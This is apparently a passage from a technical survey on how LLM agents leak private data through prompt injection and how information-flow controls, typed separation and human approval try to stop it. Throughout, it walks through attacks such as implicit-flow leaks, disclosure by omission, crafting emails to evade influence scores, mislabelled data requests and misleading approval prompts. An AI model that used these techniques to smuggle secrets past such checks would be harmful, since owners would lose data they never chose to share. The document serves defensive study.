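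The GitHub connector, which once supplied the whole lethal trifecta on its own, can now label what it returns. It marks text from public projects as public and untrusted, and text from private projects as private and trusted. If the agent reads an attacker's comment on a public project and then opens private code, its conversation becomes both untrusted and private, and the policy stops the agent from posting publicly. An agent that works only on public projects, or only on private ones, can continue without asking permission.

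Microsoft also published a sample policy for messages to a Teams channel. The program looks up the channel's members and sends the message if all of them are allowed to read it, or if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent. Otherwise it asks the user for approval and lists the members who would gain access. This should make approval requests rarer than under the owner-only rule and easier to judge, though Microsoft gives no figures from everyday use. Copilot CLI has built-in policies for only some of the GitHub connector's tools. It doesn't yet support other connectors, so an agent that uses them could still leak data through them.

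## What taint tracking misses and what it blocks needlessly

A taint tracker misses a leak when information reaches an output without its label. It blocks a message needlessly when the message carries the label of data that did not affect it. Designers can usually reduce one type of error only by accepting more of the other.

### Explicit secrecy

FIDES can stop an agent from copying the owner's bank balance into an email to a stranger. But it may not stop the agent from using the balance to decide which of two harmless brochures, both labeled public, to send. The choice of brochure then reveals something about the balance. A leak through a program's choice of action, rather than through the data it copies, is called an implicit flow.

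Explicit secrecy, the guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove for FIDES, ignores implicit flows. Let d be all the data that the agent's tools can read or change, including the attacker's inbox. Let g be the combined effect of the tool calls that the agent makes when it starts from d. Write d ≈ d' if the attacker can't tell d and d' apart, because they differ only in secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that, at every point in a run,

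g(d) ≈ g(d') for every d' ≈ d.

The same calls, applied to different secrets, must look the same to the attacker. Noninterference is stricter because it runs the agent again from d', where it may make different calls, g'. It requires that

g(d) ≈ g'(d') for every d' ≈ d.

A program with two branches shows the difference:

```
if balance > 10000:
    send("Yes", attacker)
else:
    send("No", attacker)
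```

Suppose the balance is $12,000 in d and $4,000 in d'. Run from d, the program sends "Yes", so g puts "Yes" in the attacker's inbox regardless of the balance. Therefore g(d) ≈ g(d'), and explicit secrecy holds. Run from d', the program sends "No", so g(d) and g'(d') differ and noninterference fails. If the program instead called a tool that emails the file containing the balance, the same call would send $12,000 from d and $4,000 from d', so both properties would fail.

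Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy, the weaker property, because they consider noninterference too restrictive for useful agents. They note that TaintDroid, a tracker for Android phones, and several web browsers also enforce only explicit secrecy. They consider it enough to stop most practical injection attacks when combined with rules about which sequences of actions an agent may take. The attacks in AgentDojo that try to steal data do so by copying it.

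Explicit secrecy sets no limit on what an observer can infer from the agent's decisions, although this leakage has been described as limited. A program could go through an eight-digit account number and send one of ten fixed words for each digit. Every possible path sends a fixed list of words, so explicit secrecy holds, yet the eight messages reveal the whole number. *The LLMbda Calculus* argues that the property is weakest where a program can easily turn data into decisions and leak efficiently. An agent that writes and runs its own code can do this, while one that makes a few tool calls for each request leaks more slowly.

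### A leak through the branch not taken

A tracker can catch many implicit flows by labelling decisions as well as data. If the condition of an "if" is secret, the tracker marks everything the program assigns inside it as secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL's interpreter still misses a leak through the branch a program doesn't take.

This leak is much older than language models. Austin and Flanagan, in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, give a version short enough to follow line by line. Here it is in the form of an agent's program, where "secret" is true if the balance is above $10,000:

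```
1  y = true
2  z = true
3  if secret: y = false
4  if y: z = false
5  send(z, attacker)
```

| Line | If secret is true | If secret is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y is true, public | y is true, public |
| 2 | z is true, public | z is true, public |
| 3 | y becomes false, secret | y stays true, public |
| 4 | z stays true, public | z becomes false, public |
| 5 | The attacker receives "true" | The attacker receives "false" |

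If the secret is true, line 3 changes y inside a condition that depends on the secret, so the tracker correctly marks y as secret. Line 4 then does nothing because y is false, so z keeps its original value and public label.

If the secret is false, the program skips the assignment in line 3, so y keeps its public label. In line 4, y is true, so z becomes false and stays public. In both runs, z equals the secret and has a public label, so the check in line 5 allows the program to output it. When the secret is false, y's public label is wrong, because the value of y reveals that line 3 did not change it. A tracker that watches only the current run misses this because the assignment happens only in the other run.

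The program leaks one bit and then keeps running, so it can repeat these lines to leak the next bit. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that CaMeL's version allows unlimited repetition, which would let a single run leak a 27-bit account number. As with CaMeL's leak through retries, an attacker would first need a way to influence the program.

The standard fix is the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, which stops a program if it tries to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. In the example, the rule stops the program at line 3 if the secret is true. If the secret is false, the program sends "false" as before. The attacker can still learn one bit from whether a message arrives, but the program can't leak more once stopped. Termination-insensitive noninterference ignores this kind of leak.

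LLMbda applies the rule to the conversation with the model as well as to variables. In one test, a program tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set x to true. Finally, it asks for x. The interpreter stops the program before the second message, because sending it would make the conversation secret, whereas the conversation would stay public if the secret were false.

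The rule also stops harmless programs. Austin and Flanagan give an example like this one:

```
1  y = true
2  if secret: y = false
3  y = true
4  send(y, attacker)
```

The attacker would always receive "true", because line 3 overwrites the result of line 2. But the rule stops the program at line 2 whenever the secret is true. Austin and Flanagan propose a more permissive rule with a third label, "partially leaked", for a public variable that the program has changed inside a secret condition. The program may continue until it uses such a variable to make another decision. This lets the harmless program finish but still stops the leaking one at line 4. They prove that every run that finishes under the original rule also finishes under theirs.

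A developer can prevent some of the remaining stops by marking y as secret before the decision, so that it has the same label in every run. But someone has to know where to put these marks. Austin and Flanagan suggest collecting them automatically from trial runs, which is harder for an agent that writes a new program for each request than for a website that runs the same code every day.

Another option is to check the program before it runs, when a checker can examine both branches. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, an agent system that uses the Scala compiler for this. Code that handles classified data in TACIT can't print, write files, use the network or change anything outside itself. The compiler would therefore reject line 3 of the leaking program whatever the secret was. The drawback is that the agent's model never reads the classified text, so it can't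 use its own judgement on it.

### Disclosure by omission

Attackers can also exploit an agent's decisions without any code. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an assistant that holds someone's medical details. The attacker creates a shared page that mixes true and invented records about that person, and asks the assistant to clean it up. The assistant deletes the invented records and leaves the true ones. The attacker can now tell which records are true, even though the assistant has written nothing private.

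This attack and two others by the same researchers use ordinary requests and no prompt injection. The researchers tested all three on a defence that instructs the model to get consent before sharing anything. The attacks revealed 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the attacks the defence was built to resist. The model often failed to recognise a request to edit a page as a request for information, so it did not start the consent check.

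Shim and colleagues' defence, FlowSeal, labels private records by source and intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something, rather than depending on the model to recognise the risk. In a test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the clean-up attack revealed 34.7% of items from an agent using an earlier defence, PrivacyChecker, and none from an agent using FlowSeal. Across all their tests, FlowSeal kept leaks between 0% and 3.3%, and agents using it completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences.

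These results support checking every change an agent makes that others can see, including deletions. They are weaker evidence about hijacked agents, because Shim and colleagues excluded prompt injection from the attacks they considered. FlowSeal also uses a separate language model to judge whether a proposed output reveals a protected record, which makes that part of its protection probabilistic.

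### How one email taints a whole task

CaMeL's interpreter keeps labels on the values in its programs, but *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* points out that a value loses its label once it enters the model's conversation, for example in a printed result. FIDES and LLMbda avoid this by labelling the conversation itself, but this makes the labels spread.

A language model computes each new token from all the tokens before it. Any input token can therefore influence any output token, so simple labels suffer from "taint explosion" (Storek, Holzer and colleagues, *GIF*, 2026). Even a sentence on an unrelated subject gets the label of every email the model has read.

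Suppose the owner asks an agent to prepare for a team meeting, and the task takes ten steps. The agent has no hidden variables, and its main model reads everything directly. It follows the policies from the FIDES tests. An email must satisfy either the trusted-action policy or the permitted-readers policy, a calendar invitation must satisfy both, and a payment must satisfy the trusted-action policy.

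| Step | What the agent tries to do | Result | Conversation's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the team's calendar | Allowed | Trusted; owner and team |
| 2 | Email the agenda to the team | Allowed | Trusted; owner and team |
| 3 | Read an email from the caterer | Allowed | Untrusted; owner |
| 4 | Tell the team which room to use | Blocked | Untrusted; owner |
| 5 | Tell the caterer how many people are coming | Blocked | Untrusted; owner |
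| 6 | Read the notes of the last meeting | Allowed | Untrusted; owner |
| 7 | Ask the team for their slides | Blocked | Untrusted; owner |
| 8 | Invite the team to a rehearsal | Blocked | Untrusted; owner |
| 9 | Pay the caterer's deposit | Blocked | Untrusted; owner |
| 10 | Report to the owner | Allowed | Untrusted; owner |

Only the owner and the team may read the calendar, and only the owner and the caterer may read the caterer's email. A conversation that contains both may therefore be read only by the owner. After step 3, the agent can write to nobody else, which makes it an owner-only agent.

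Two of the five blocks are reasonable. The bank details for the deposit come from the caterer's email, which an attacker could have forged. The number of guests comes from a calendar that the caterer isn't allowed to read. The blocks at steps 4, 7 and 8 are unnecessary, because those messages use nothing from the caterer's email. But the tracker can't detect this, since a hijacked model could have put anything in them.

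A conversation is more likely to become untrusted during a longer task. If each step has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in untrusted text, the conversation is still trusted at the start of the tenth step only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). If the chance is one in five, that falls to 13%.

*On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (Buiras, Stefan and Russo, 2014) describes the same problem in ordinary programs, where it is called "label creep". A program's label rises each time it reads something more secret, until the program can no longer do anything useful.

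Benchmark failures overstate how much of this blocking is needless. *The LLMbda Calculus* discusses TypeGuard, an agent that enforces similar policies through the programming language Haskell. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with the policies off and 8 with them on, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers observe that many of the tasks need flows "that no secure policy would admit". A better tracker could not recover those tasks, because completing them means breaking the policy.

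### Keeping only the labels that mattered

A tracker could try to leave out the labels of the parts of the conversation that had no effect on a particular output. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, by Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, describes a method that passes on only the labels of the inputs that influenced the output. Costa and colleagues explain that the method identifies these inputs and then has the model write its response again from those inputs alone. At step 4 of the example, the model would write the message about the room again without the caterer's email, so the new message would have the calendar's label and could go to the team.

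Siddiqui and colleagues tried two ways of finding the influential inputs. One uses retrieval, which selects relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. The other uses a type of language model that makes predictions by looking up similar passages. They compared both with asking the model itself which label its output should have. In tests with an agent, their approach did better in more than 85% of cases. But asking the model is a weak alternative, since a hijacked model can give the wrong label, and the 85% figure does not measure how often an attacker could get private data through.

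Rewriting the response gives some protection against errors. If the method wrongly decides that the owner's notes had no influence, the new response still can't copy from them, because the model no longer has them. But the decision about what to leave out may itself depend on a secret, which weakens this protection.

An attacker could exploit this with an email that tells the agent to reply with the owner's balance if it is above $10,000, and with "Hello" otherwise. If the balance is $12,000, the reply needs the owner's notes, so it keeps their private label and the program blocks it. If the balance is $4,000, the model may write "Hello" just as well without the notes, in which case the reply loses the private label and goes to the attacker. The attacker learns whether the balance is above $10,000 by seeing whether a reply arrives. Buiras and colleagues warn of the same danger in ordinary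 programs, where a change of label can itself be a covert channel. If the tracker gave both replies the private label, the program would block both and the attacker would learn nothing about the balance.

### GIF's measure of influence

Storek and colleagues' method, Geometric Information Flow (GIF), estimates how much a span of input text affects a later output, such as the recipient in a tool call, instead of sorting inputs into those that mattered and those that didn't. It uses the model's Jacobian, a table of how fast each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. From this, GIF calculates an upper limit on the mutual information between the span and the output, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other.

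A textbook case with one input and one output shows how a rate of change can limit information. Suppose the input varies randomly with variance σ², the output changes J times as much as the input, and random noise with variance τ² is added to the output. If the variation and the noise follow normal distributions, the output reveals

½ log₂(1 + J²σ²/τ²) bits

about the input. With σ² = τ², a rate of J = 3 gives about 1.7 bits, while J = 0.1 gives only 0.007. A tracker could ignore the label of a span whose limit was close to zero.

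A machine-checked proof shows that GIF's limit is locally sound, meaning it holds for small changes around the actual input. Storek and colleagues report near-perfect recall on benchmarks for prompt injection and privacy leaks, so GIF flagged almost every flow it should have. Recall doesn't measure false alarms, though, because a tracker that flagged everything would have perfect recall. When they added small language models to clear harmless flows, the combination did at least as well as GPT-5.5 as a judge, at as little as 1/81 of the token cost. Estimates from small models also carried over to models up to 200 times larger, which matters because companies rarely give customers the access needed to compute a Jacobian.

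GIF's main limitation against an attacker is that it is local. Suppose an injected instruction tells the model to write "Yes" if the balance is above $10,000 and "No" otherwise, and the balance is $4,000. Changing the balance to $4,001 leaves the answer at "No", so the rate of change is close to zero. Yet the answer reveals that the balance is not above $10,000. A real model may respond less abruptly than in this example, because GIF works with the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, not with dollars. Even so, a limit for small changes doesn't guarantee a limit for all possible secrets.

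An attacker could also search for text that has a strong effect but a low score. If a defender scores text with a small public model, the attacker can run the same model and try thousands of versions of an email before sending one. The attacker could instead split an instruction across several emails so that each has too little influence to keep its label. High recall on a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure how well GIF would resist attacks designed against it.

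### APPA's disposable branches

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cautious labels but changes where the agent reads untrusted text. When an agent needs to read something that would restrict its later actions, it can create a temporary copy of itself, called a child branch. The child starts with the parent's conversation, reads the untrusted text and takes on its label. The child can return only an answer from a fixed set, and the parent then discards the child. The parent's conversation and label stay unchanged.

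In the meeting example, the agent could read the caterer's email in a branch that may return only "confirmed" or "not confirmed". The main conversation would stay trusted and readable by the team, so steps 4, 7 and 8 would go ahead. Paying the deposit would still need an exception, because the branch couldn't return an account number.

The idea has a precedent in LIO, the Haskell system that Buiras and colleagues extended. LIO can raise a program's label for one part of its work, then restore the old label and keep the result in a sealed value with its own label. Quarantined models also isolate untrusted text, but developers usually build them into an agent as a permanent second model, while APPA lets an ordinary agent create a branch only when it needs one.

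Before a tool call runs, APPA works out what label the conversation would have afterwards and checks the call against that label. This matters for tools that read and send data in one step, such as a test tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A check on the conversation's current label would allow that call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. After the call, APPA checks what the tool returned before adding it to the conversation, in case the tool's description was wrong.

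Kravchenko and colleagues also prove that an agent can't unblock a message by reading more. Labels only become more restrictive as the agent reads, so an excluded recipient stays excluded. So that the model doesn't just keep trying, APPA responds to a blocked call by listing the permitted steps that could help, such as a one-time approval.

In 6,600 test runs on security tasks and simulated office work, APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs that tested its protection. If those runs were independent, attacks of the same kind could still succeed up to about 0.2% of the time.

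APPA doesn't estimate influence, so an attacker can't exploit an underestimate. But a hijacked child can return a false answer from the permitted set, such as "confirmed" when the caterer has cancelled. APPA guarantees only that the answer has the right form, and the developer has to decide whether to trust it. Discarding a branch doesn't undo what the child did through its tools, so APPA has to check the child's tool calls too. Kravchenko and colleagues exclude timing channels from their guarantees.

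### Wrong labels at the source

All of these methods start from the labels that data has when it enters the agent. If a label is wrong at that point, even a tracker that works correctly will pass the error on.

Taint tracking can miss an injection in text that the owner pastes in. Suppose the owner pastes a stranger's email and a bank letter containing an account number into the chat and asks for help with a reply. Unless the developer chooses other labels, FIDES labels all of it like any other message from the owner, as "trusted, readable by everyone". An instruction hidden in the email then counts as the owner's own, and the account number counts as public. If the model obeys the instruction and sends the number to the stranger, the message passes both the trusted-action and permitted-readers policies.

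The developer could treat everything pasted as untrusted and private. But the program may not be able to tell pasted text from typed text, and owners also paste their own instructions. The program could ask the owner each time, but that adds another question the owner may answer carelessly.

A shared document often has no single correct label. Suppose the owner, a manager and an outside contractor have all edited one. If a tool labels it {owner} because the owner created it, the contractor's additions count as trusted. If the tool labels it {owner, manager, contractor}, the whole document becomes untrusted, even if the contractor wrote only one paragraph. FIDES lets a tool label each part of its result separately, but this helps only if the document service has a record of who wrote each part. Even then, a label would be wrong if the manager had pasted in a paragraph from a stranger's email.

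The list of readers can be wrong too. If the owner removes someone's access after the agent has read a document, the label in the conversation still includes that person. The sharing settings may also fail to reflect who should control the information. In Shim and colleagues' example, one person's assistant holds another person's mental health diagnosis. A label based on whose mailbox contains the diagnosis would let the wrong person decide whether to share it. FlowSeal's labels are meant to record whose information it is, but someone still has to specify this when the record first arrives.

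Many tools supply no labels, so the developer has to choose a default. If unlabelled results count as trusted and public, the tracker misses leaks. If they count as untrusted and private, one such tool can block most of the agent's later actions. APPA postpones the choice by marking these results "unknown". The agent can work with them until it attempts an action that depends on the missing label. An approved procedure must then supply the label, within limits set in advance. If no procedure applies, APPA blocks the action. Its safety proof assumes that each procedure returns a label at least as strict as the correct one, so a more lenient label would undo the protection.

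No rule for passing labels along can correct these mistakes. An agent could receive the same text, labeled "trusted", whether a colleague or an attacker wrote it. The label is wrong if the attacker wrote it, but the tracker must make the same decision in both cases because it has only the text and the label. Allowing the resulting message would permit the attack, while blocking it would stop the colleague's legitimate request. The tracker could distinguish the cases only with outside information, such as a verified record of who wrote the text.

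The proofs also depend on correct labels. LLMbda's theorem guarantees that data labeled secret won't affect public results except through whether a run finishes, but it doesn't protect an account number labeled public.

A developer can treat every item whose label is in doubt as untrusted and readable only by the owner. A false label then can't cause a leak, but the agent needs an exception to send anyone else anything based on those items.

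## Letting selected information past the owner

A friend emails to ask when the owner could meet on Thursday. The owner's calendar is full that day except for 3 p.m., so the obvious reply is "3 p.m." An owner-only agent can't send that reply without approval. Taint tracking also blocks it, because the calendar is private to the owner and the friend's email is untrusted.

The reply needs two exceptions. One is declassification, which means deliberately letting confidential data reach people its label excludes. Here, that data is one free hour from the calendar. The other is endorsement, which means deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted. Here, that data is the friend's request for a time on Thursday. Many useful tasks need at least one of these exceptions. An agent that books a flight declassifies a passport number, and an agent that pays an invoice endorses the account number printed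 on it.

An exception can easily be too broad. If the developer changed the calendar's label to {owner, friend}, a hijacked model could send the friend every appointment in it, including Thursday's hospital visit.

### What, who, where and when

*Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, sorts formal definitions of safe release according to what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

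To answer the first question, let r(s) be the information that the agent may release from the secrets s, such as the first free hour on Thursday. Confidentiality then requires that

A(u, s) = A(u, s') for every u, whenever r(s) = r(s').

The friend must see the same thing for any two calendars with the same first free hour, even if the 10 a.m. entry is a hospital visit in one and a haircut in the other. This requirement is ordinary noninterference if r is the same for all secrets, and it protects nothing if r(s) = s.

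The condition can also fail to protect a secret when the permitted release is encrypted. Suppose the owner lets the agent publish encrypted copies of a file, always using the same key. Two different files never have the same encrypted copy, so r(s) = r(s') only if the files are identical. The condition would then hold even if the agent published the file unencrypted. Sabelfeld and Sands found this flaw in an existing definition and propose the general principle that a permitted release must not mask other leaks.

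A limit on how much a system releases is not enough if an attacker can choose what it releases. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may reveal up to four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. If the attacker can choose which digits, four purchases reveal all 16.

A developer could restrict where release happens by writing one short function that takes a day and returns the first free hour, and letting no other calendar data out. The developer could also restrict when release happens by allowing the function to answer each person once a week. Sabelfeld and Sands mention a similar rule for software sales, in which the seller releases a key only after confirming payment.

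### Robust declassification

*Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) proposes that an attacker must not be able to influence what a system releases or whether it releases anything. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic) illustrates this with a program that releases a secret z if a public variable x is true. An attacker who can change x controls whether the program releases z, and one who can copy another secret into z controls what it releases. The release is robust only if the attacker can do neither.

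In the notation used so far, an agent is robust if, for every pair of secrets s and s',

if A(u, s) = A(u, s') for some text u, then A(v, s) = A(v, s') for every text v.

If an agent is robust, an attacker who emails it learns no more than one who only watches. The developer therefore only has to check what the agent releases when nobody is attacking it. For example, an agent that emails the owner's free hours to their partner every Sunday is robust if nothing strangers write changes the message.

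Chong describes how an attacker can exploit a release that isn't robust. A login program reveals whether a guessed password is correct, so an attacker who can overwrite the stored password with another secret can test guesses at that secret. The calendar function has the same weakness if a hijacked model can edit the calendar. The model could block out hours in a pattern that encodes the owner's account number, and the attacker could then ask when the owner is free.

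According to Costa and colleagues, the trusted-action policy on its own is a form of robust declassification, because it allows only releases that nothing untrusted can have influenced.

A meeting reply can't meet this standard, because the sender learns about whichever day they ask about. Dongol's relative security allows the reply, since an agent that ignored all injections would send it too. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that robustness is too strict for many acceptable systems, and add endorsement to relax it. The developer could endorse only the requested day from the friend's email, limited to one of five weekdays. The weaker property that Myers and colleagues define, qualified robustness, treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything. The developer therefore has to accept that an attacker may ask about any day, but the email still can't change who gets the answer or which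 data it comes from.

LLMbda has an explicit command for endorsement. Garby and colleagues proved that using this command weakens the integrity guarantee but not the confidentiality guarantee. An agent that endorses a forged invoice may pay the wrong person, but the endorsement doesn't permit it to reveal anything labeled secret.

### Counting the bits in an answer

A developer can narrow an exception by limiting answers to the fixed types described earlier. FIDES can include an answer's type in its label and rank the types by how much information they can carry. A policy can then let an untrusted "yes" influence an action while blocking an untrusted sentence. Costa and colleagues did not enforce these types in their tests because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them. Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit, since nobody can tell from a "yes" alone whether it was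 a harmless release or a leak.

The same types can limit what an agent tells outsiders. If the agent chooses each reply from n options, one reply carries at most log₂ n bits, and k replies carry at most k log₂ n bits. The table shows how many replies a hijacked model would need to leak an eight-digit account number.

| Form of reply | Possible replies | Maximum per reply | Replies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
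| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit | 27 |
| One hour of an eight-hour day | 8 | 3 bits | 9 |
| One hour of a 40-hour week | 40 | 5.3 bits | 5 |
| Any list of hours in a 40-hour week | 2⁴⁰ | 40 bits | 1 |

If the agent can choose not to reply, silence counts as one more possible value. The limit also has to apply to all recipients combined, because an attacker can write from several addresses.

These replies would look like ordinary offers of a time, because restricting their form doesn't ensure that the hours come from the calendar. If the fixed function, rather than the model, chooses the hour, the account number can't affect the reply unless someone has first encoded it in the calendar. The replies would still gradually reveal the calendar itself. Forty yes-or-no answers, one for each working hour, show which hours the owner is busy that week.

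A single bit can also trigger a harmful action. Suppose the owner tells the agent to cancel Thursday's hospital appointment if the hospital writes to say it has moved. A false "yes" from the quarantined model would then make the agent cancel the appointment. A policy for accepting untrusted yes-or-no answers should therefore depend on the action they would trigger. For example, it might let them trigger a new calendar entry, but not a cancelled treatment or a money transfer.

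### Type-directed privilege separation

In *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three systems in which a quarantined agent reads the untrusted text and a privileged agent takes the actions. The quarantined agent may pass the privileged agent only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list.

Their meeting scheduler resembles the example above. The quarantined agent reads the other person's emails and returns a list of proposed time slots, but it can't see the calendar. The privileged agent sees the calendar and the slots, but not the emails, and decides whether to accept a time or propose others. Any description of the meeting goes into a hidden variable, which the program later copies into the calendar entry.

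In the attack on the scheduler, the other person asked for the user's full calendar data. Jacob and colleagues also attacked a shopping agent through product reviews and a programming agent through bug reports.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
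| Meeting scheduler | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The separation had almost no downside where a few numbers or times were enough. Fixing a bug usually requires an explanation of what is wrong, but the privileged agent got only a file and some line numbers.

For the scheduler, an attack counted as successful only if a reply contained a secret code from the calendar's event descriptions, so learning the user's busy hours by proposing one slot after another would not have counted. The permitted types are also designed only to keep instructions out, so they can still carry secrets. A number is unlikely to work as an instruction, but a rule that allowed any whole number in an outgoing message would let an account number through.

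Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that typed answers don't stop deception. In their example, an attacker floods social media with negative posts to mislead an agent that trades stocks. Their shopping agent reduces each review to two scores and takes the median, which works only if most reviews are genuine.

### Standing permissions in GAAP

An owner who doesn't want to answer the same question repeatedly can give permission once and have the program remember it. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, describe a system called GAAP that works this way:

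1. The model writes a plan in a small programming language made up of tool calls and "if" statements. The plan refers to private data by name, such as "date of birth", so the model doesn't need to see the value.

2. An interpreter runs the plan, fills in the values and labels each one with its name or source. A document's label, for example, is its file path.

3. Before each tool call, the interpreter works out who would receive which items. Short descriptions of the tools help with this, for example by specifying that an email's contents reach the person in the "to" field.

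4. The interpreter looks for a stored decision on each pair of item and recipient. If there is none, it asks the user and saves the answer, unless the user allows the release only once.

GAAP also keeps a log of what it has released. Suppose an agent gives an airline the user's passport number to check in for a flight, and the user later asks the agent to forward the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number, so GAAP adds the number's label to the confirmation and checks whether the friend is allowed to have the number.

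Stanley and colleagues assume that the attacker may control everything the model writes and some or all of the outside services. They also treat the model provider as a recipient that needs permission. When GAAP blocks a call, the plan continues with an error value labeled private, so that an attacker can't learn anything from the refusal. Private data can still leak if the user types it into a request, because GAAP treats requests as public. GAAP also doesn't protect integrity.

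Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP against seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and it leaked nothing. Two defences that rely on a language model's judgement each failed on at least some tasks against five of the seven attacks. GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than an undefended agent. On two larger benchmarks, it cost 2.9 times as much to run and took an average of 188 seconds per task instead of 28.

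Across 100 tasks, stored permissions reduced questions from 3.8 to 1.5 per task. This probably overstates the reduction for a new user, because 80 of the tasks were variations on the other 20. The researchers also answered the questions themselves, mostly with prepared answers, so the tests don't show how well real users would decide.

A permission in GAAP covers a whole item, which is too broad for the meeting reply. If the owner lets the friend receive calendar data, a hijacked model can later send the friend the rest of the calendar. A developer could instead add the free-hour function as a tool and describe its result as a separate item. The owner could then permit "free hour" for the friend and keep "calendar" private. However, GAAP's protection would then depend on both the function and its description being trustworthy.

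In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin suggests a simpler standing permission, where the owner approves individual chats for the agent to take part in. This permission depends only on the recipient, so a hijacked agent could send anything it had read to an approved chat.

### Approval of each release

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the decision with the owner but is designed to ask less often. Before each action, a screener predicts which parts of the conversation the action needs. The screener is either a second language model or a small neural network that measures which text the model is attending to. The program hides everything more private or less trusted than the selected parts, and the action gets the label of what remains. If that label satisfies the tool's policy, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the owner has to approve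 it. The owner would still have to approve the free-hour reply, but not a message that uses only public information.

In a test of 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks, asking before every tool call led to unnecessary requests in 11 tasks. RTBAS made unnecessary requests in three tasks when it screened with the language model and in six when it screened with the neural network. Both versions failed to ask in four tasks where they should have. According to Zhong and colleagues, the screener's mistakes make the agent less useful but not less secure, because the model can't copy text that the program has hidden. But an attacker may still learn something from the program's choice of what to hide, as with the rewriting method of Siddiqui and colleagues.

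RTBAS also stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated its policy, but in that test the program refused each suspicious action instead of asking anyone, so the result doesn't show how people would have answered.

Buterin's rule requires the human and the model to both agree, though the human could override the model's objection, but only with much more effort or after a delay. The delay could help an owner who has been rushed into a decision. The model's agreement adds no protection if the attacker controls the model.

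### How people answer approval requests

The best usage data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue".

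Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these results to support replacing most manual approval with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome.

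If owners did no better with outgoing messages, approval would add little protection. If the model obeyed 10% of malicious emails and the owner approved 86.4% of the resulting requests, the attack would succeed 8.6% of the time instead of 10%. Owners may well do better, because an unfamiliar recipient is easier to spot than a dangerous line of code. Neither GAAP's tests nor those of RTBAS measured whether they do.

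Claude Code users are much more selective about plans, which describe a whole piece of work before it starts, than about individual commands. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of plans and infers that they read plans carefully but approve commands by reflex. Users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, such as wanting the work done differently. Still, the difference suggests that an owner might think more carefully about one request for a whole task than about twenty small ones.

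### Attacks on the approval request

Costa and colleagues warn that human approval is vulnerable to social engineering as well as fatigue. A hijacked agent could mislead the owner by making dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one, or by putting the account number at the bottom of a long message. If the model writes the description in the approval window, it could describe a message to the attacker as a reply to the bank.

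The surrounding program can prevent the last of these by writing the request itself and, as in Dongol's Call Approval example, sending only the exact text the owner saw. GAAP's requests name the file and the recipient's address but don't necessarily show the file's contents. An agent could try to exploit this by copying the account number into a file called "recipes.txt" and asking to send that file. GAAP's log records the copy, so the interpreter would also check whether the recipient may have the account number.

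A subtler attack on GAAP would mislabel data. When a plan needs a value that GAAP has not stored, the model chooses a name for it and GAAP asks the owner to supply it. A hijacked model could use the name "booking reference" to request a password reset code that the owner has just received. If the owner enters the code and then lets the attacker's website receive the booking reference, GAAP will enforce that permission as designed and let the code through to the attacker.

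RTBAS could use its labels to tell the user which kinds of private data an action would reveal, since someone may be willing to share a credit card number but not a social security number. The version that uses a language model identified the exact set of categories for about 70% of tool calls. An owner who relied on this list would sometimes refuse a harmless message or approve a message that reveals more than the list shows.

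### When the attacker controls the model

The mechanisms provide different guarantees if the attacker controls everything the model writes. The table lists these guarantees, assuming that the surrounding program works correctly and that timing leaks no information.

| Mechanism | What still holds | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses from n replies | At most log₂ n bits leave per reply | Any secret the model has read, a little at a time |
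| Fixed function computes the reply | Only the function's results leave | Free hours, plus anything the model can write into the calendar |
| Standing permission for each item and recipient | Each item goes only to recipients the owner has approved for it | Everything in an approved item |
| Approval of exact text | Only text the owner has approved leaves | Anything the owner overlooks or can't recognise |

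Type-directed separation doesn't appear in the table because it assumes the attacker can only write text for the quarantined agent to read. An attacker who also controlled the privileged agent could hide calendar details in the list of proposed times. At nine hourly slots a day, a week has 63 slots, so a single list could carry up to 63 bits.

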